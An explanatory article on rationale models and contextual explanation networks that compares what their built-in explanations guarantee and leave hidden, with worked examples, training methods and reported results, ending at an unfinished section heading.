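# Contextual explanation networks and rationale-selecting models: what their explanations show and what they leave hidden

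## Models that give an explanation as part of making a prediction

Rationale models and contextual explanation networks (CENs) are neural networks that produce an explanation as part of making a prediction. A rationale model selects a few words of a text and predicts from those words alone. For each case, a CEN generates a small formula that a person can read, then applies it to make the prediction. Both were designed because an ordinary neural network computes its answer from so many learned numbers that reading them does not show why it classified a review as positive or a household as poor.

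Researchers disagree about how much it helps to have a model produce an explanation as part of its prediction. Anyone can inspect the selected words or the formula, and the answer depends on them. But an opaque neural network produces them, and in a rationale model a second opaque network usually turns the selected words into the answer.

### Explanations after the fact and explanations built in

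The usual way to explain a neural network is to train it first and analyse it afterwards. This gives a post-hoc explanation, which is computed after the prediction by a method that played no part in making it. A well-known example is LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016. To explain why a network rated a review as positive, LIME makes many altered copies of the review, for instance with some words removed, and runs the network on each. It then fits a simple model, typically a weighted sum over a handful of words, to the network's ratings, with the copies closest to the original counting most. The simple model's weights serve as the explanation, but the network never uses them to produce its ratings.

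That independence makes LIME applicable to any network, but it is also LIME's weakness. In *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) describe methods of this type as making "an educated guess" about the inside of the model, with no guarantee that the guess is right.

The alternative is to build the explanation into the network, so that the network can't make a prediction without it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists "ante-hoc", "inherently interpretable" and "explainable-by-design" among the names for such models. In *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), Marcinkevičs and Vogt follow the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in sharply distinguishing models designed to be readable from explanations attached to unreadable ones, and they place contextual explanation networks (CENs)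 among the readable models.

These labels do not guarantee that a model's explanations can be trusted. Ji and colleagues caution that giving a network a separate part for the contribution of each feature does not make those contributions meaningful, since without further constraints that part may pick up spurious correlations. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that should be tested in the same way as any post-hoc method. They had in mind the precedent of attention weights, which many text networks compute to set how much each word contributes to an internal summary. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation until several papers in 2019 cast doubt on that view.

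### A review classifier that passes on three words

A rationale model might process this invented film review in two steps: "The second act drags and the music is loud but the acting is superb and the ending really moved me." First, a network called the selector reads the whole review and marks three words, "acting", "superb" and "moved". Then a second network, the predictor, receives those three words with the other seventeen blanked out, and outputs "positive". The user sees the three marked words, called the rationale, next to the answer.

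In symbols, the input is x and the selector's output is a mask m, a string of zeros and ones with one digit per word. Here m has twenty digits, with ones in positions 12, 14 and 19. The predictor works on m ⊙ x, where the sign ⊙ means that each word meets its own digit: a one keeps the word and a zero blanks it. The whole computation is then

m = selector(x), answer = predictor(m ⊙ x).

A select-then-predict model selects part of the input as a rationale, then makes its prediction from that part alone. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced the neural version and tested it on beer reviews that rate several qualities separately. For a beer with five stars for its look, the desired rationale was "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". A rationale was meant to be short but enough to give nearly the same prediction as the full text. The selector learns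 without being shown which words are correct. It trains jointly with the predictor to make the final answer accurate, with a penalty on long or scattered selections.

Papers use different names for the same two parts. Lei and colleagues call the selector a "generator" and the predictor an "encoder". *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) calls them the generator and the predictor, and *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) calls them the selector and the classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, prefer the word "highlight" to "rationale", because "rationale" suggests that the model chose the words with a human-like intention, which it may not have.

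### A poverty classifier that reads an image and weighs survey answers

A CEN divides its input into two parts. One part, the context c, can be raw material that no person could usefully put into a formula, such as the pixels of an image. The other part consists of attributes x, variables that mean something to a human reader. (In a rationale model x stands for the whole input; in a CEN it stands for the attributes only.) An opaque network, the context encoder, turns the context into a set of numbers θ, the parameters of a simple model. The simple model then makes the prediction from the attributes:

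θ = encoder(c), answer = simple model with parameters θ, applied to x.

*Contextual Explanation Networks* (Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing, 2017) illustrates the design with groups of households in Uganda, which the network classifies as poor or not poor. The context is satellite images of the area. The attributes are 65 variables from a survey of living standards, such as the reliability of the water source and the share of houses with walls of unburnt brick. The simple model is linear, so it multiplies each attribute by a weight and adds up the results.

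As an invented example, suppose that a positive total means "poor", and that for an image of a town the encoder produces a weight of 2 for unburnt brick walls and −1 for reliable water. For an image of open country, it produces 0.5 and −3. A household with both features scores 2 − 1 = 1 in the town and is classified as poor, but scores 0.5 − 3 = −2.5 in the country and is classified as not poor. The survey answers are identical, so the difference comes entirely from the weights. The trained network of Al-Shedivat and colleagues behaved somewhat like this. It learned to use two linear models, one mostly for urban areas and the other mostly for rural ones, and the two gave quite different weights to features such as the water source and brick walls.

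LIME also produces a list of weights, so its explanations can look exactly like a CEN's. According to *The Intriguing Properties of Model Explanations* (2018), LIME justifies a prediction with an explanation that was not used to make it, whereas a CEN makes the prediction by applying the explanation. Changing θ in a CEN may therefore change the prediction, while changing a weight in LIME's list has no effect on it.

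### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its answer, and plausible if it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg stressed this distinction in their first 2020 paper because so much published work had blurred it.

Their example of plausibility without faithfulness is a text generator that is trained on human-written explanations and then explains the decisions of a separate model. Its explanations may read very well, but nothing ensures that they match how the model made its decisions. This is most dangerous when the stakes are high. A judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but false explanation, may be worse off than a judge who gets no explanation.

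An explanation can also be accurate but unconvincing. A review classifier might learn to count exclamation marks because enthusiastic reviewers in its training data used a lot of them. If its explanation consisted of three exclamation marks, most readers would think it had malfunctioned, even though the explanation would be correct. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) notes that neither accuracy nor plausibility implies the other.

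Plausibility and faithfulness also call for different evidence. People can judge plausibility, so it can be measured with a user study or by comparing the explanation with words that annotators have marked as decisive. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, lists scores from such comparisons under plausibility. Faithfulness cannot be judged by looking at the explanation, because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who already knew how the model worked would not need one. A test of faithfulness has to change the model and check whether the explanation changes too. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned parameters of networks with random ones, and many post-hoc methods still produced reasonable-looking explanations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) concludes that a method whose output does not change under this test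 fails to explain anything about the model.

Much of the dispute over rationale models depends on how faithfulness is defined. In their paper on highlights, Jacovi and Goldberg observe that the literature accepts a rationale as faithful if it was provably the only input to the predictor. Every select-then-predict model meets that standard by construction. The general definition of faithfulness also covers how the selector used the words it left out, since that is part of how the model reached its answer. A rationale can therefore fully meet the narrow standard while barely meeting the general one. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness in the general sense comes in degrees, because any explanation shorter than the computation leaves something out. On that view, it makes more sense to ask how faithful a rationale is, and for which inputs, than to look for a single counterexample.

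### Entropy and mutual information

A selector could encode its own prediction in the words it selects for the predictor. Researchers use two quantities from information theory to measure how much of this information reaches the predictor.

Start with a large pile of reviews, half of them positive and half negative. To pass the labels on to a friend, a person has to send one yes-or-no signal per review, and the information in one such signal is one bit. This is the entropy of the label: the average number of bits it takes to convey it, or equivalently how uncertain the friend is beforehand. If nine reviews in ten were positive, the entropy would fall to about 0.47 bits, because a long list made up mostly of "positive" compresses well. If all of them were positive it would be zero. The formula is

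H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where Y is the label and p(y) the share of reviews with label y.

Now suppose that the friend already has the mask for each review, though none of the words. Mutual information is the saving this brings. *Mutual information and the encoding of contingency tables* (2024) describes it in just this way, as the information saved in sending one set of labels to somebody who already knows another. Write H(Y|M) for the uncertainty about the label that remains once the mask is known, which is the conditional entropy. Then

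I(Y; M) = H(Y) − H(Y|M).

If the selector always takes words from the first half of a positive review and the second half of a negative one, the mask determines the label, and the mutual information between them is 1 bit. If the selector follows this pattern in only nine out of ten reviews of each kind, 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the label remain, and the mutual information is 0.53 bits. If the masks are unrelated to the labels, the mutual information is zero.

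If the selector also always passes on the word "the", the word itself gives no information about the film, but a predictor that registers its position can still give the right answer every time. This is encoding, in which the choice of features carries information about the answer beyond what the values of those features carry. A selector that passes on "superb" wherever it appears need not be encoding anything, since the word itself indicates a positive review. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) treats the selection as a binary code. There are 1,140 ways to choose three words out of twenty, enough to encode about ten bits, and a positive-or-negative label takes only one.

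The same measure applies to a CEN, with the parameters θ in place of the mask. If θ alone leaves almost no uncertainty about the answer, the survey variables add almost no information.

### What each design shows and what it hides

| | Rationale model | CEN |
|---|---|---|
| Open to inspection | The words that reach the predictor | The weights, and what each attribute adds to the total |
| Certain by construction | The predictor had no other words | The answer follows from the weighted sum |
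| Opaque | Why the selector chose these words, and how the predictor used them | Why the context encoder produced these weights |

In the film review, the user can be sure that the predictor never received "drags", but the selector did. The selector may have skipped the word as unimportant, or it may have reached "positive" in some other way and then passed on three words to match. The rationale would look the same either way. The user also can't tell whether one of the words "acting", "superb" and "moved" was enough for the predictor, or whether their number or position mattered more than their meaning. In *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) argue that everyone already accepts that the predictor is a black box. If the selector is one too, they ask, "exactly what about the model is interpretable?"

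A CEN with a linear model fully shows how it uses the attributes, because a user can redo the sum by hand and see how much the brick walls added. The user cannot see why this satellite image led to a weight of −3 for reliable water. The weights may reflect something true about rural poverty, or the encoder may have recognised a poor district from the image and produced weights that yield "poor" for nearly any survey answers. Al-Shedivat and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, noting that where the context already predicts the answer well, a CEN may learn to ignore the attributes, and its explanations become essentially meaningless.

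Researchers disagree about whether one readable step can explain a decision when an opaque network comes before it and, in a rationale model, another comes after. The answer depends partly on the conceptual question of what an explanation has to cover. It also depends on whether the selector learns in training to encode its own prediction in the mask, which has to be settled empirically.

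## The case that the selected words are the explanation

Defenders of rationale models start from the fact that the predictor receives only the rationale, so a word outside it cannot have affected the predictor's step. No post-hoc method has this exclusion guarantee, which follows from how the model is built and doesn't need to be established by experiment.

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) state this view most clearly in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, where they call rationales faithful "even if the classifier is arbitrarily complex". The user knows exactly which text the classifier used, even when the classifier is a huge network that nobody understands.

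### What the guarantee covers

Suppose two reviews x and x′ have masks m and m′. The guarantee is that

if m ⊙ x = m′ ⊙ x′, then predictor(m ⊙ x) = predictor(m′ ⊙ x′).

If two reviews have the same words in the same positions after masking, the predictor gives them the same answer, whatever else they contain. In the invented film review, for example, replacing "drags" with "sparkles" leaves the answer "positive" as long as the mask stays the same. This guarantee covers only the predictor. The selector reads the whole review, so it might choose other words after the change, and the answer might then change too.

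It also sets only an upper limit on what the predictor used, since the predictor may have ignored part of what it received. Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020) acknowledge this about their own model in *Why do you think that?*. The model passes on whole sentences, so the user learns which sentence the answer came from, but not whether all of that sentence mattered.

Even with these limits, the guarantee is more than a heatmap of attention weights can offer. Text networks such as Google's language model BERT compute a vector for each word that includes information from the surrounding words. A heatmap may show a high weight on "superb" while the vector at that position also contains information about "drags". Jain and colleagues therefore call it misleading to draw such weights over the original words. A select-then-predict model removes the unselected words before the predictor computes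 its vectors.

### Learning to select without marked words

Lei and colleagues turned their two criteria, short and sufficient, into a cost that a network could minimise. For a review with the true rating y, on a scale from 0 to 1, the cost of a mask m is

cost(m) = (predictor(m ⊙ x) − y)² + λ₁ · (words selected) + λ₂ · (switches),

where a switch is any point at which a selected word stands next to an unselected one. The first term enforces sufficiency. The second keeps the rationale short, and the third favours phrases over scattered words.

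In the film review, the mask for "acting", "superb" and "moved" selects three separate words, so it has six switches. "Acting is superb" also has three words but only two switches. Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁ and tried values of λ₁ between 0.0002 and 0.0004. At 0.0003, the penalty is 0.0045 for the scattered words and 0.0021 for the phrase. The scattered words are therefore worth choosing only if their squared error is more than 0.0024 lower than the phrase's, which is a large difference compared with the average squared error of 0.0087 that their best network had on full beer reviews.

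This loss is hard to minimise because the mask contains only zeros and ones. A neural network normally learns by gradients. For each parameter, the training procedure computes how the loss would change if the parameter moved slightly, then moves it in the direction that lowers the loss. Raising the selector's probability for "superb" from 0.60 to 0.61 usually leaves the mask, and therefore the error, unchanged. Occasionally the digit flips and the error jumps, but neither case provides a gradient that training can use.

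In principle, training could avoid the problem by averaging the training objective over all possible masks, weighted by the probability p(m|x) that the selector gives each of them. That average changes smoothly with the selector's parameters. But a review of 20 words has about a million possible masks, and one of 145 words, the average length in the beer data, has more than 10⁴³.

REINFORCE, a method that Williams published in 1992, estimates the slope of this average from a few masks. It rests on the fact that the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. With ∇ for the gradient with respect to the selector's parameters,

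∇ Σ p(m|x) cost(m) = Σ p(m|x) · cost(m) · ∇ log p(m|x).

The right-hand side is again an average over masks drawn from the selector, so a few random draws can estimate it. The procedure draws some masks, runs the predictor on each, and lowers each mask's probability in proportion to its loss. A mask with a loss of 0.05 is pushed down five times as strongly as one with a loss of 0.01. Over many rounds, probability moves towards the masks with lower loss. The predictor is trained at the same time on the same samples, using ordinary gradients.

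The selector gets one number for the whole mask, with no indication of which word made the mask good or bad, so the estimates are noisy. When Jain and colleagues trained the method five times on short sentences from film reviews, changing only the random seed, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) ranged from 0.49 to 0.83.

### The beer reviews

Lei and colleagues used reviews from BeerAdvocate, a website whose users rate the appearance, smell, palate and taste of beers. These ratings are strongly correlated, at 63.5% on average between aspects, so a selector trained on smell could have succeeded by picking words about taste. To prevent this, the researchers chose 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect in which the ratings diverged more, and trained a separate model for each aspect. They left out taste because its ratings were still too strongly correlated with the overall rating.

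The test used 994 reviews in which people had labelled each sentence with the aspects it described. Precision is the share of selected words that lie in a sentence about the right aspect. The test compared the selected words with the highest-weighted words from an attention network and from a simpler classifier based on single words and word pairs.

| Aspect | Share of words selected | Precision, rationale model | Precision, attention | Precision, simpler classifier |
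|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 14% (13% for the others) | 96.3% | 80.6% | 38.3% |
| Smell | 7% | 95.1% | 88.4% | 21.6% |
| Palate | 7% | 80.2% | 65.3% | 24.9% |

The selector learned only from the ratings. Its precision was low early in training and rose after a few passes through the data. This is encouraging for a defender of the view, because training the model to predict well from few words was enough to lead the selector to the passages a person would point to.

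In a second experiment, the model had to find similar questions on a help forum for the Ubuntu operating system. It scored 54.6 on a standard measure of ranking quality when it used 11.6% of the words in the question text, and 53.0 when it used the full text. It scored 60.0 with the questions' titles, which people had written as summaries.

Precision is a coarse measure of plausibility, because even the word "the" counts as a hit if it comes from a sentence about the right aspect. The exclusion guarantee does not depend on this result and would hold equally for a selector with a precision of 10%.

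### Other ways to train the selector

Later researchers kept the two-part design and looked for ways to train it more stably. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replaced the strict zeros and ones with weights that are often exactly 0 or 1 but can also lie in between. For each word, the selector outputs two numbers that set the shape of a probability distribution between 0 and 1. The method stretches this distribution slightly, for instance to the range from −0.1 to 1.1, then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. In one setting they illustrate, about 16% of draws are exactly 0, 21% are exactly 1 and the rest lie in between.

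The randomness comes from a separate number drawn before the selector's output enters the formula, so the weight is a smooth function of that output nearly everywhere and ordinary gradients can pass through it. Bastings and colleagues could also compute the expected number of selected words directly, so a user can request a given share of the text, such as 13%. On the beer reviews, at nearly the same selection rates as Lei and colleagues, precision rose to 98.1% for appearance, 96.8% for smell and 89.8% for palate.

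This smoothness slightly weakens the explanation the user sees. When the trained model makes a prediction, a word may still have a weight such as 0.4, so it reaches the predictor at reduced strength. The guarantee still holds for words with a weight of zero. But a plain highlight would hide differences in strength among the other words that the predictor can use.

Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, concentrated on length. Their selector chooses whole sentences. They started from the information bottleneck, a principle for compressing data, which here means minimising

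I(X; Z) − β · I(Z; Y).

X is the document, Z the rationale, Y the label, and β sets how much the label counts. The rationale should retain little information about the document and a lot about the label. Neither amount of information can be computed directly for a large network, so training uses a derived substitute, which is the usual prediction error plus a penalty whenever the selector's probability of choosing a sentence departs from a preset value π. If people typically mark 10% of a document as evidence, π is 0.1.

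The penalty keeps rationales short because it is much larger for including a sentence than for leaving one out. With π at 0.1, giving a sentence a selection probability of 0.9 adds a penalty of about 2.5 bits, while giving it 0.01 adds only about 0.1. Including a sentence is therefore worthwhile only if it improves predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. On long film reviews, the model scored 84.0, compared with 78.6 with a plain penalty on length and 91.0 for a model that read everything. On a fact-checking task, the corresponding scores were 84.7, 83.1 and 89.5. When a quarter of the training examples came with human-marked evidence, the model's fact-checking score rose to 88.8.

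In fact-checking, the predictor receives the claim as well as the evidence, and Paranjape and colleagues never mask the claim or question. The guarantee that the predictor sees only the selected words therefore covers only the document. If the predictor judged claims by their wording alone, the model would still present a rationale from the document.

Jain and colleagues gave up joint training altogether. Their method, FRESH, works in three steps:

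1. A first network learns the task from full texts. Any post-hoc method, such as attention weights or gradients, then scores how much each word mattered to it.
2. A simple rule turns the scores into a rationale, for instance the highest-scoring 20% of words or the best unbroken passage of that length.
3. A new predictor learns the task from these rationales alone and never sees a full text.

The guarantee holds even if the scores in step 1 do not accurately describe the first network, because that network does not make the final prediction. A method with no claim to faithfulness can therefore supply rationales that are faithful, in the narrow sense, to a different predictor. The table compares the F1 scores of the better version of each method (scattered words or one passage) at the same rationale length.

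| Task | Share of text kept | Full text | Lei and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Topic of news items | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Outcomes of medical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Reading comprehension | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

FRESH loses little accuracy on long documents. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the older method, though, because Jain and colleagues cut its rationales to a fixed length at test time. They did this after finding that jointly trained selectors tended to pass on either everything or nothing. They also acknowledge that how the words are selected and how the predictor uses them remain unexplained.

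### What a user can do with a rationale

Bastings and colleagues imagine someone who must check how a large collection of documents was classified but can't read them all. Jain and colleagues mention checking whether a model exploits sensitive features such as gender. They also cite Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), who identify three purposes for explanations of text classifiers: revealing how a model behaves, justifying its predictions, and helping people investigate uncertain predictions. An explanation could help someone dispute a decision, find a fault in the model or decide how far to follow its advice.

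An example in *Learn from A Rationalist* fits all of these. A model reads a radiology report, predicts cancer and gives the hospital's name as its rationale. Perhaps the training data contained many cancer patients from a specialist clinic. Because of the exclusion guarantee, the doctor knows that the predictor received no description of the scan, and can set the prediction aside and read the report. For the same reason, a patient could object that the final step used no medical finding. An engineer could delete hospital names from the training data, retrain the model and see whether accuracy falls.

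A LIME explanation that ranked the hospital's name first would support much weaker conclusions, because the network had read the whole report and the findings might also have contributed. Rationales are most useful for ruling out evidence. But the selector did read the findings, and critics reply that these may have influenced which words it passed on.

Glockner and colleagues used the guarantee to expose a fault in a benchmark. Their model runs BERT on each sentence of a document separately, together with the question, to produce a label and a confidence score. The sentence with the highest confidence becomes the rationale, and its label becomes the answer. Training weights the loss on each sentence by its confidence, so the model learns to assign high confidence to sentences that lead to correct answers.

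They applied the model to MultiRC, a reading test where it must judge whether a proposed answer to a question is true. Every question is meant to require several sentences, so a model that reads one sentence at a time should do badly, but it got 66.8% right on average, against 67.7% for BERT with the whole passage. The chosen sentences suggested a reason, since those it chose when answering "true" usually shared many words with the proposed answer.

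To test this explanation, the researchers built a tiny classifier whose only inputs were two numbers, a sentence's word overlap with the question and its word overlap with the answer. It reached an F1 score of 58.1 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 67.3 for BERT and 36.3 for always giving the more common label. BERT scored 93.3 on the questions that all three training runs of the single-sentence model had solved, and 11.8 on those that none of the runs had solved. Good scores on MultiRC evidently did not prove that a model reasoned across sentences. Glockner and colleagues could use the single-sentence results because they knew that the predictor had received no evidence from a second sentence.

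With the same restriction, the model performed much worse than BERT on film reviews, getting 60.6% right against BERT's 90.1%. Reviewers praise and criticise in the same text, so one sentence can't show whether a review is positive overall.

Rationales may also save people reading time. Jain and colleagues asked people to judge the sentiment of 100 film reviews from a single passage of each. Readers were right for 92% of the reviews when FRESH selected the passages, and for 84% when passages of the same length were chosen at random. On the reading test, the figures were 69% and 65%. FRESH's selection helped, but by less than the 92% alone would suggest.

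### The claim in 2025 and 2026

*Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) still repeats this view without qualification, stating that the design "guarantees" that the selected features are the ones used for the prediction. Taken literally, this claims more than the exclusion guarantee, which does not establish that the predictor used everything it received.

The paper's own contribution, a training method called REKD, addresses a "chicken and egg" problem. The selector needs a competent predictor to learn which features matter, and the predictor needs good selections to become competent. This problem is worst for small networks, so REKD first trains a large rationale model as a teacher for a small one. The small model, the student, learns partly from its own errors and partly by imitating the teacher's probabilities for selecting each feature and for each answer. The student rounds each selection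 to zero or one when it makes a prediction, but ignores the rounding when it computes gradients. A temperature setting starts high, which spreads the teacher's probabilities more evenly, and falls during training until each choice strongly favors one option.

The experiments covered film reviews and small photographs, with ten runs of each student. The method divides each photograph into 196 patches, and the selector kept about 15% of them. On a set with ten kinds of object, the smallest student's accuracy rose from 79.7% to 93.6%, compared with 96.8% for the same network given whole images. On film reviews, with about a tenth of the words, the smallest student's accuracy rose from 86.3% to 89.2%, which is higher than the 87.7% it reached as an ordinary classifier of full reviews.

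Most of the gain came from the teacher's selections. On the ten-object photographs, the smallest student reached 93.0% when it imitated only the selections and 65% when it imitated only the answers. A defender can read this as a sign that the selections contain real knowledge about the task, which can be transferred from one network to another. But accuracy would also rise if the masks themselves signaled the answer. *Learn from A Rationalist* concedes that select-then-predict models remain vulnerable to such covert signals, which other researchers have tested for directly.

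*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, from 2025, also claims faithful rationales, but on different grounds. One network reads the whole text and outputs both an answer and, for each possible class, a score for every word. To train the scores, the method makes two altered copies of the text, one with the low-scoring words faded out and the other with the high-scoring words faded out. The same network then classifies both copies. Training favors scores for which the network still predicts the right class from the first copy but not from the second. The classifier learns only from unaltered texts.

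The paper argues that such rationales explain the classification without determining it. Because the classifier takes every word as input, the method can't guarantee that the unselected words had no influence, so whether the highlighted words mattered has to be measured. The paper tests this by deleting the highest-scoring words, in steps from 5% to 95% of the text, and recording how far the probability of the correct class falls on average. On film reviews, it fell by 0.85 for the new method and by 0.21 for a jointly trained selector and predictor of the kind Lei and colleagues introduced. The new method also had a slightly higher F1 score there than an ordinary network (0.975 against 0.965), which the paper attributes to chance variation between training runs.

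The low figure for the older design is consistent with its guarantee, which covers only the words the predictor received when it made the original prediction. The guarantee does not establish whether the predictor would have answered differently without those words. Deleting the rationale from a long review leaves other sentences that express the same opinion, and a predictor that now receives them can probably still find the answer.

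## The case for generating a simple model for each input

A rationale model shows which words reached the predictor but not what the predictor did with them. A CEN replaces the predictor with a simple model that a person can read, and uses an opaque network only to set that model's weights for each input. Al-Shedivat and colleagues released the design in 2017 and published a revised version, with some updated figures, in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2020.

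The benefit is clearest when the context and the attributes come from separate sources, like the satellite images and the survey in Uganda. The weights then depend only on the image, so if a household's value for one attribute changes, the total changes by exactly that difference times the attribute's weight. A user can therefore work out by hand what the model would have predicted if the household had had reliable water. A rationale doesn't allow this calculation, because the user would have to run the predictor to find out how it responds to a different word.

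### Weights that depend on the circumstances

Ordinary linear regression gives every case the same weights. In 1993, the statisticians Hastie and Tibshirani proposed varying-coefficient models, in which each weight is a smooth function of some other variable:

y = β₁(c) · x₁ + … + βₚ(c) · xₚ + ε,

where ε is random error. In their original work each weight depended on a single number, such as time. A model of heart disease might, for instance, give smoking a weight that rises with age.

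The classical way to estimate the weights for a given age is to run a regression in which people of similar age count most. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a review that Xing co-wrote, explains that this improves on fitting a separate model to each age group, which leaves small groups with poor estimates. But the regression requires a measure of how similar two contexts are, which is easy to define for ages and hard for satellite images. A CEN needs no such measure because it trains one network on all the contexts together. A single pass through that network then produces the weights for a new image.

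The general definition of a CEN also covers encoders that spread probability over several possible sets of weights:

P(y | x, c) = ∫ P(y | x, θ) P(θ | c) dθ.

Here P(y | x, θ) is the simple model, which gives the probability of answer y for attributes x when the weights are θ. P(θ | c) is the probability the encoder gives those weights in context c. The integral averages the simple model's answers over all possible weights, with more probable weights counting more.

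In their experiments, Al-Shedivat and colleagues used a deterministic encoder, which outputs one set of weights φ(c) for each context. All the probability then sits on that set, and the integral reduces to

P(y | x, c) = P(y | x, θ = φ(c)).

With two classes, the simple model converts its weighted sum s to a probability, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). Training raises the probability of the correct answers. Because the weights vary smoothly with the encoder's parameters, ordinary gradients can train a CEN without the random sampling that Lei and colleagues used.

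### Building each model from a shared dictionary

An encoder that can output any weights has two drawbacks. The weights may be unstable and overfit the training data, and a different formula for every case gives no overview of what the model has learned. Al-Shedivat and colleagues therefore restricted the encoder to mixing K linear models from a shared dictionary, which they call atoms:

θ = α₁θ₁ + … + α_Kθ_K, where no α is negative and they add up to 1.

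The encoder outputs only the proportions α. Training fits the atoms together with the encoder, using a penalty that pushes many of the atoms' weights to zero, so each atom uses few attributes.

Take the invented households in Uganda again, with a town atom that gives unburnt brick walls a weight of 2 and reliable water −1, and a country atom that gives them 0.5 and −3. For an image of the edge of a town, suppose the encoder outputs proportions of 0.7 and 0.3. Then

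- the weight for brick walls is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.55, and
- the weight for reliable water is 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × (−3) = −1.6.

A household with both features scores −0.05, which gives a 49% probability of being poor, so the model narrowly classifies it as not poor. If the same household were closer to the centre, with proportions of 0.9 and 0.1, the weights would be 1.85 and −1.2, and its probability of being poor would be 66%.

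A mixture of experts, a design that Jacobs and colleagues published in 1991, averages the answers of the models instead of their weights:

P(y | x, c) = α₁P(y | x, θ₁) + … + α_K P(y | x, θ_K).

At the edge of the town, the town model alone gives the household a 73% probability of being poor, and the country model gives it 8%. Their average in the proportions 0.7 and 0.3 is 53%, so this design classifies the household as poor. The CEN uses the same atoms and proportions but classifies the household differently, because it applies a single list of weights instead of averaging the predictions of two contradictory lists. Mathematically, a mixture of experts is the case of the general definition in which the encoder spreads its probability over K fixed sets of weights. In the original version, the experts could be arbitrarily complex and received the same input as the part that set the proportions,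 so they were not necessarily readable.

The size of the dictionary determines how flexible a CEN is. With one atom, a CEN applies the same ordinary linear model to every case. Al-Shedivat and colleagues tried sizes from 1 to 512 and found a critical size below which the error rose considerably. With enough atoms, a CEN was as flexible as a deep network.

### Poverty in Uganda

The poverty experiment used 500 groups of households for training and 142 for testing. With so little data, Al-Shedivat and colleagues reused a network that had already learned to predict the brightness of lights at night from satellite images. They kept it fixed and trained a small network on top of it to choose among 16 atoms. The table gives accuracy and AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random poor group above a random group that is not poor.

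| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model on image features | 62.5% | 68.1% |
| Linear model on survey variables | 75.7% | 82.2% |
| Neural network on both together | 77.4% | 78.7% |
| Mixture of experts | 77.9% | 85.4% |
| CEN | 81.5% | 84.2% |

The images alone predicted poverty poorly, but they helped when the CEN used them to set the weights for the survey variables. This fits the idea that the signs of poverty differ from place to place. The evidence is thin, though. Of 142 test cases, the CEN classified about eight more correctly than the linear model on the survey variables, and about five more than the mixture of experts, which had a higher AUC than the CEN.

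The trained encoder used only two of the 16 atoms, the urban and rural models, and it usually picked one of them instead of mixing the two. A researcher could therefore read the whole model as two short lists of weights and a map of where each applies. Few explanations of neural networks give such an overview, and the encoder learned the split without any labels for urban and rural areas.

### Film reviews, digits and photographs

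In a test on 50,000 IMDB film reviews, half held out for testing, the context was the full text of each review. The attributes were either the 2,000 most frequent words, excluding words such as "the", or 200 topics that a separate program had found in the reviews. The CEN misclassified 6.52% of the test reviews with words as attributes and 6.24% with topics. The lowest earlier error for a model trained only on the same labelled reviews was 7.33%. By 2019, networks pretrained on huge amounts of other text had already reduced the error to about 4%.

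The weights mostly made sense. In most reviews, a topic about bad acting and plots had a strongly negative weight, and a topic about great stories and performances had a strongly positive one. Genre topics, such as Bollywood films or soap operas, had weights close to zero, which Al-Shedivat and colleagues took as a sign that the model had no bias for or against a genre. In the 2017 version, one atom gave a positive weight to a topic about children and Disney and a negative weight to one about sex and violence, and another atom did the reverse, perhaps because violence counts against a family film but not against a thriller.

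With topics as attributes, the CEN matched the ordinary network's accuracy using about a tenth of the training reviews. Al-Shedivat and colleagues see this as evidence that explaining while predicting helps a network learn. But the gain was only moderate with words as attributes, and it disappeared on images of handwritten digits. The topics themselves may account for part of the gain, since the CEN receives them as a ready-made summary of each review.

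For images, the context was the full picture, and the attributes were either a coarse grey version of it or measurements of edge direction in small blocks. With the edge measurements, the CEN misclassified 0.73% of MNIST digits, against 0.75% for an ordinary image network. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, it misclassified 9.2%, against 9.4%. Making the last step linear therefore did not reduce accuracy on either collection.

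These are weak tests of the explanations, though. A linear model with fixed weights on the same edge measurements misclassified 48.6% of the photographs, so nearly all the improvement depends on how the encoder changes the weights. An encoder that powerful might determine the answer without the attributes. The explanation is also a list of hundreds of weights on edge directions. Marcinkevičs and Vogt cite a relevant point from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, that a linear model with very many inputs is no easier to understand than a compact neural network.

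The proportions α were informative in themselves. Some atoms in the digit model matched different ways of writing a zero. The model usually relied on one atom when it was right, but often spread its proportions over many when it was wrong or when researchers had altered the image to fool it. A user could treat widely spread proportions as a warning, although Al-Shedivat and colleagues caution that this does not protect a CEN against such attacks.

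### Survival in intensive care

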